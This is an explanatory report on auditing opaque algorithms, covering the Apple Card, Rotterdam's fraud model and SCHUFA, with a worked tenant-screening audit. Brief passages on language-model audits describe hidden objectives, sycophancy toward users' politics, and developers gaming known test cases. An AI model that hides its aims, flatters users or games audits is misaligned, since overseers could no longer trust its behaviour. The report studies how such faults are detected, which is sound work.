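Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing a short task for a small payment. In the first forecasting experiment, they spent about ten minutes and earned $1.36 on average. None of the experiments involved judges, regulators or caseworkers doing their jobs, and the doctors in the skin study were making diagnoses from photographs rather than reviewing a company's refusal to explain.

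Officials differ from these participants in ways that could make them harder or easier to deflect. A judge hears from opposing lawyers, who have an incentive to attack an empty explanation. A regulator can order a bank to hand over its model, and deals with the same bank repeatedly. But a caseworker with 60 files to finish may have to justify every departure from the score, but not decisions to accept it. Both reactions occurred in Idaho, where a hearing officer would not review the budget method and a judge kept rejecting the state's notices.

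None of the experiments told people that a decision was too complex to explain and then recorded whether they gave up. An agency could test this by planting errors in practice files and letting its caseworkers ask the vendor about any result. The vendor would randomly say that the model is too complex to explain, give a vague reason, or give a specific one. The agency could then count how many caseworkers asked a second question and how many errors they found.

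## Audits of systems in use, and how to test a claim

A caseworker who doubts a vendor's answer can do little more than ask again, but a regulator, a court's expert or a persistent journalist can sometimes examine the system. How much they learn depends on what they get to see, as audits of a credit card, a welfare model and a credit bureau illustrate.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference. An Apple co-founder reported a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions.

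The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the state's banking regulator then read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It mainly used regression to estimate whether women and men with similar finances received different results. They received similar results, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

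The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank did so every time, naming factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. Complexity had therefore not prevented the bank from explaining its decisions. But its customer service staff did not have the reasons, and customers had to wait six months to appeal a credit limit. The bank dropped the waiting period within days of the complaints.

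The regulator checked that the bank's reasons were lawful and seemed consistent with its credit policy. Rerunning the model with each stated reason removed would have been a stricter test. The regression also treats income and credit history as fair grounds for a decision, although the regulator warned that both reflect past discrimination.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained and tested the model.

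The journalists took nearly two years to get the material. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both its code and the trained model. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds, but it sent charts of the data in a file that accidentally contained the real records. According to PS News (2023), the city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations.

The model had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Nobody could follow as many as 4,500 questions in their head. But the journalists could make two copies of the records, list everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compare the scores. With everything else unchanged, the model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men. In the same kind of test, it flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch.

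The journalists also found faults in the model unrelated to its complexity. Age was the most important input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Many people's language was recorded as "0", and the city admitted it did not know what this meant. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent more accurate at finding fraud than random selection.

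Complexity did limit the audit in one way, because the journalists could not test every combination of 315 inputs. They instead built a few profiles from interviews and their earlier results. The model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man, but some untested combination may have been flagged even more often. A bigger limitation was that the city did not say which people in the data had committed fraud. Without that information, Braun and colleagues could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether it was wrong about them more often.

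Rotterdam's code included a script for finding groups that the model flagged too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city says that other internal checks revealed bias it could not remove, and it suspended the model in 2021.

### Donated SCHUFA records

The OpenSCHUFA campaign tried to work out SCHUFA's secret formula without access to the model. In early 2018, two German organisations, the Open Knowledge Foundation and AlgorithmWatch, asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reports that people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests but donated only about 3,000 records. After the GDPR took effect that May, SCHUFA gave people much less data, and later donations were unusable.

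Journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the records. They found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them, and that almost a quarter of the people had at most three entries on file. In one case, two versions of the same industry score differed by up to 10 percent, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. A customer's result could therefore depend on which version the bank had bought.

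The campaign did not reconstruct the formula. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores*, an article in a German banking journal, points out that the sample covered only 0.0042 percent of the people on file. The main problem was how the sample was selected, since a random sample of 3,000 can describe a whole country fairly well. The donors were volunteers, mostly from certain social groups, and the analysts could not choose which cases to see. Young men seemed to score worse, for example, but they may also move house more often and have shorter credit histories. The Open Knowledge Foundation acknowledged that the data could not show exactly how such factors affected the score.

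Auditors could have worked out SCHUFA's scoring much more easily if they had been able to choose the test cases. Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018), in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz*, proposed a law requiring credit bureaus to provide an interface where anyone could enter invented people and see their scores. SCHUFA used logistic regression, and a standard conversion turns the probability from such a model back into a weighted sum. If the model added up 100 inputs, 101 well-chosen test cases would be enough to calculate every weight. Gigerenzer and colleagues concede that such testing gradually reveals the secret, but argue that competitors would still lack the organisation needed to run a credit bureau.

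The obstacle to reconstructing SCHUFA's score was therefore secrecy. In 2026 the bureau published the points for its new score, and people learned more about that score from them than they had learned about the old ones from the donated records.

In a newer campaign, described in *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, the privacy organisation noyb plans to compare more than 28,000 scores from the credit bureau CRIF with people's actual finances. This could show whether the scores are reliable even if the formula stays secret.

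### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor may only be able to submit test cases, or may also have access to past data, the software, or the people who built it.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing an entry changes the decision | Faults that none of the test cases trigger |
| Past data and outcomes | How often the system is right, and whether a simple rule does as well | How people would have fared if the decision had been different |
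| Code and weights | What the software calculates, including steps before and after the model | Why the developers designed it that way |
| Staff and documents | Where the data came from, what the developers tested, who can overrule the result | Anything the staff do not know or do not disclose |

In Rotterdam, the journalists had the weights but used them mainly to run as many queries as they liked. They learned about the missing young people from the training data, about the unused script from the code and the city's reply to their questions, and about the meaningless language entry from city officials. Queries alone would have shown that the model flagged women more often than men, but not that the city had a script to test for differences by gender and didn't use it.

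*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a system is not enough for a thorough audit. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries can prove that a fault exists but can rarely prove that there is none. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter that blocked a harmful one.

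The paper's example is a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it doesn't flatter users this way. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can check whether the activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently.

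*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system. Queries test the actual system instead of a description of it, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of leaks than fuller access. This is compatible with Casper's argument, since query access may still be too little to answer some questions.

Querying a model can often explain much of why it refused one applicant. In the experiments on language models described earlier, tools for reading activations did not help predict which edits would change a response. But no number of queries can confirm a vendor's assurance that its model *never* penalises a group, because that assurance covers every possible applicant.

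### Audits of large language models

Audits of language models had no widely adopted standards in January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers did most of the testing themselves and chose which results to publish. The outside auditors they invited could usually only query the model and read short summaries of how the developer had built it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have since tested some models before release, by agreement with the developers.

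In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find the secret aim of the model that added chocolate to recipes. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only submit queries, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence about queries in general. The successful teams also used the training data, so the result does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

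Audits of this kind look for hidden aims or dangerous abilities, and finding none would not tell a loan applicant why a model rejected her application. Results can also go out of date. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and about 30 percent of the inputs changed between the 2017–2018 version and the one the journalists tested. An auditor therefore has to record which version made the disputed decision, and the operator has to keep a copy of that version.

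### Confidential review and its costs

Vendors object that auditors could leak their secrets. Courts deal with this through protective orders, as in the New Jersey case about DNA software, and can punish anyone who breaks one.

Casper and colleagues describe other precautions. An auditor can run tests on the vendor's computers without receiving the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and have the vendor run them on the real one. For fuller access, the auditor can work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a vendor's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

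Confidential review protects the vendor, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer. Gigerenzer and colleagues criticised German credit bureaus for commissioning and paying for the expert reports that data protection officials used to assess the bureaus. A regulator can avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the expert itself and charging the vendor a fee.

The cost of an audit depends heavily on how much the operator cooperates. The Idaho plaintiffs had to sue before their experts, who cost more than $40,000, could examine the formulas. But an AI agent with permission to query a language model could investigate one of the model's mistakes for a dollar or two. An operator who cites the cost of an explanation should therefore say how much of that cost comes from analysis and how much from disputes over access.

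### Testing a tenant-screening vendor

Suppose a vendor sells landlords a model that recommends accepting or refusing each applicant for a flat. An applicant asks why a landlord refused her, and the vendor replies that its AI weighs hundreds of factors in ways too complex to explain. A regulator decides to test this claim, starting with the steps that take the least work.

#### 1. Pin down the claim

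The regulator asks the vendor to state in writing what it cannot explain, to whom, and after how much effort. The vendor answers that its engineers, with full access and a day per case, cannot identify five or fewer factors that account for a refusal. This claim is much narrower than the original reply, and the regulator can refute it by finding such factors.

#### 2. Separate secrecy from complexity

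The regulator offers to have an expert who does not work for any competitor examine the model under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor still refuses access, secrecy is at least part of the obstacle, and the regulator may have to order disclosure before it can test anything else.

It also includes a question about what the engineers do when a landlord reports an obviously wrong recommendation. If they have a tool for tracing such mistakes, they can explain at least some decisions.

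#### 3. Fit a simple rival

The vendor accepts the agreement and supplies records of past applicants. An analyst uses some of these records to build a rule from five factors, such as income relative to rent and previous rent arrears. As in the earlier comparisons with simpler models, the analyst then tests the rule on other cases. The test uses 10,000 people who moved in, some of them against the model's advice, and the records show which of the 10,000 later fell seriously behind with the rent.

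The rule and the model agree on 9,600 of the 10,000 people. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the other 400 cases can show which is more accurate. The model is right in 210 of them and the rule in 190. The model's lead is

(210 − 190) ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 percentage points.

Chance could easily produce this lead. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 400 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and each side would be right in 200 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A split at least as uneven as 210 to 190 would occur about one time in three.

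However, the result does not prove that the rule and the model are equally accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a lead of 0.2 points for the rule to a lead of 0.6 points for the model. The analyst would need about 80,000 cases to have a good chance of detecting a true lead of 0.2 points. But the 10,000 cases make it unlikely that the model's complexity prevents more than about six mistakes per 1,000 tenants.

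These figures apply only to people who moved in. Suppose landlords followed the model's advice and turned away another 3,000 applicants. Nobody knows whether those applicants would have paid their rent, but the analyst can still run the rule on them, and finds that it would have refused 2,700 and accepted 300.

If all 300 would have fallen behind, the model was right about each of them and leads across all 13,000 people by (20 + 300) ÷ 13,000, or about 2.5 percentage points. If all 300 would have paid, the rule leads by (300 − 20) ÷ 13,000, or about 2.2 percentage points. The true difference is probably well within this range, but the missing outcomes create much more uncertainty than chance does, and collecting more records of accepted tenants would not reduce that uncertainty.

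Rotterdam similarly knew the outcomes only for people it had investigated. About half the people in its training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The vendor could likewise ask landlords to accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, and could itself cover any unpaid rent. The regulator could also trace refused applicants who found a flat elsewhere, although their new landlords may have picked the most reliable of them.

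The missing outcomes affect the comparison of accuracy, but not whether the rule reproduces the model's decisions. The rule reproduces 2,700 of the 3,000 refusals, or 90 percent. This suggests that most refusals have a short explanation, but the model may have used other factors that usually occur with the five in the rule.

#### 4. Check whether explanations predict new decisions

After seeing these results, the vendor offers to list up to five reasons for any refusal, chosen using Shapley values. If a list is complete, the model should accept the applicant once the listed problems are removed. To test this, the regulator picks 200 refused applicants without telling the vendor in advance, changes all the listed entries to typical values for accepted tenants, and runs the model again. It changes the entries together because an applicant may have two problems that would each be enough for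 a refusal.

The model now accepts 170 of the 200. Improving any five important entries might make most applicants acceptable, so the regulator repeats the test, giving each applicant the changes from another applicant's list. If the model then accepted 165, the lists would contain little information specific to each applicant. It accepts only 90, so the lists do contain information about particular refusals. If the vendor's model were a language model that explained its decisions in prose, the regulator could instead test whether the explanations help people predict the model's answers to altered applications.

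#### 5. Have an independent expert inspect the system

The vendor's lists do not account for 30 refusals, so the regulator's expert examines the code and documents and questions the engineers. The expert finds that a separate program searches court records for evictions before the model runs. The program matches people by surname and year of birth, and in 22 of the 30 cases it attached a stranger's eviction to the applicant's file. The regulator's reruns missed this because they changed only the entries on the vendor's lists, which did not include court records.

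The expert spends the agreed day on each of the other eight refusals and cannot find five or fewer factors that account for the decision. The vendor's claim has survived in only those eight of the 200 cases, and an expert with more time might still explain some of them.
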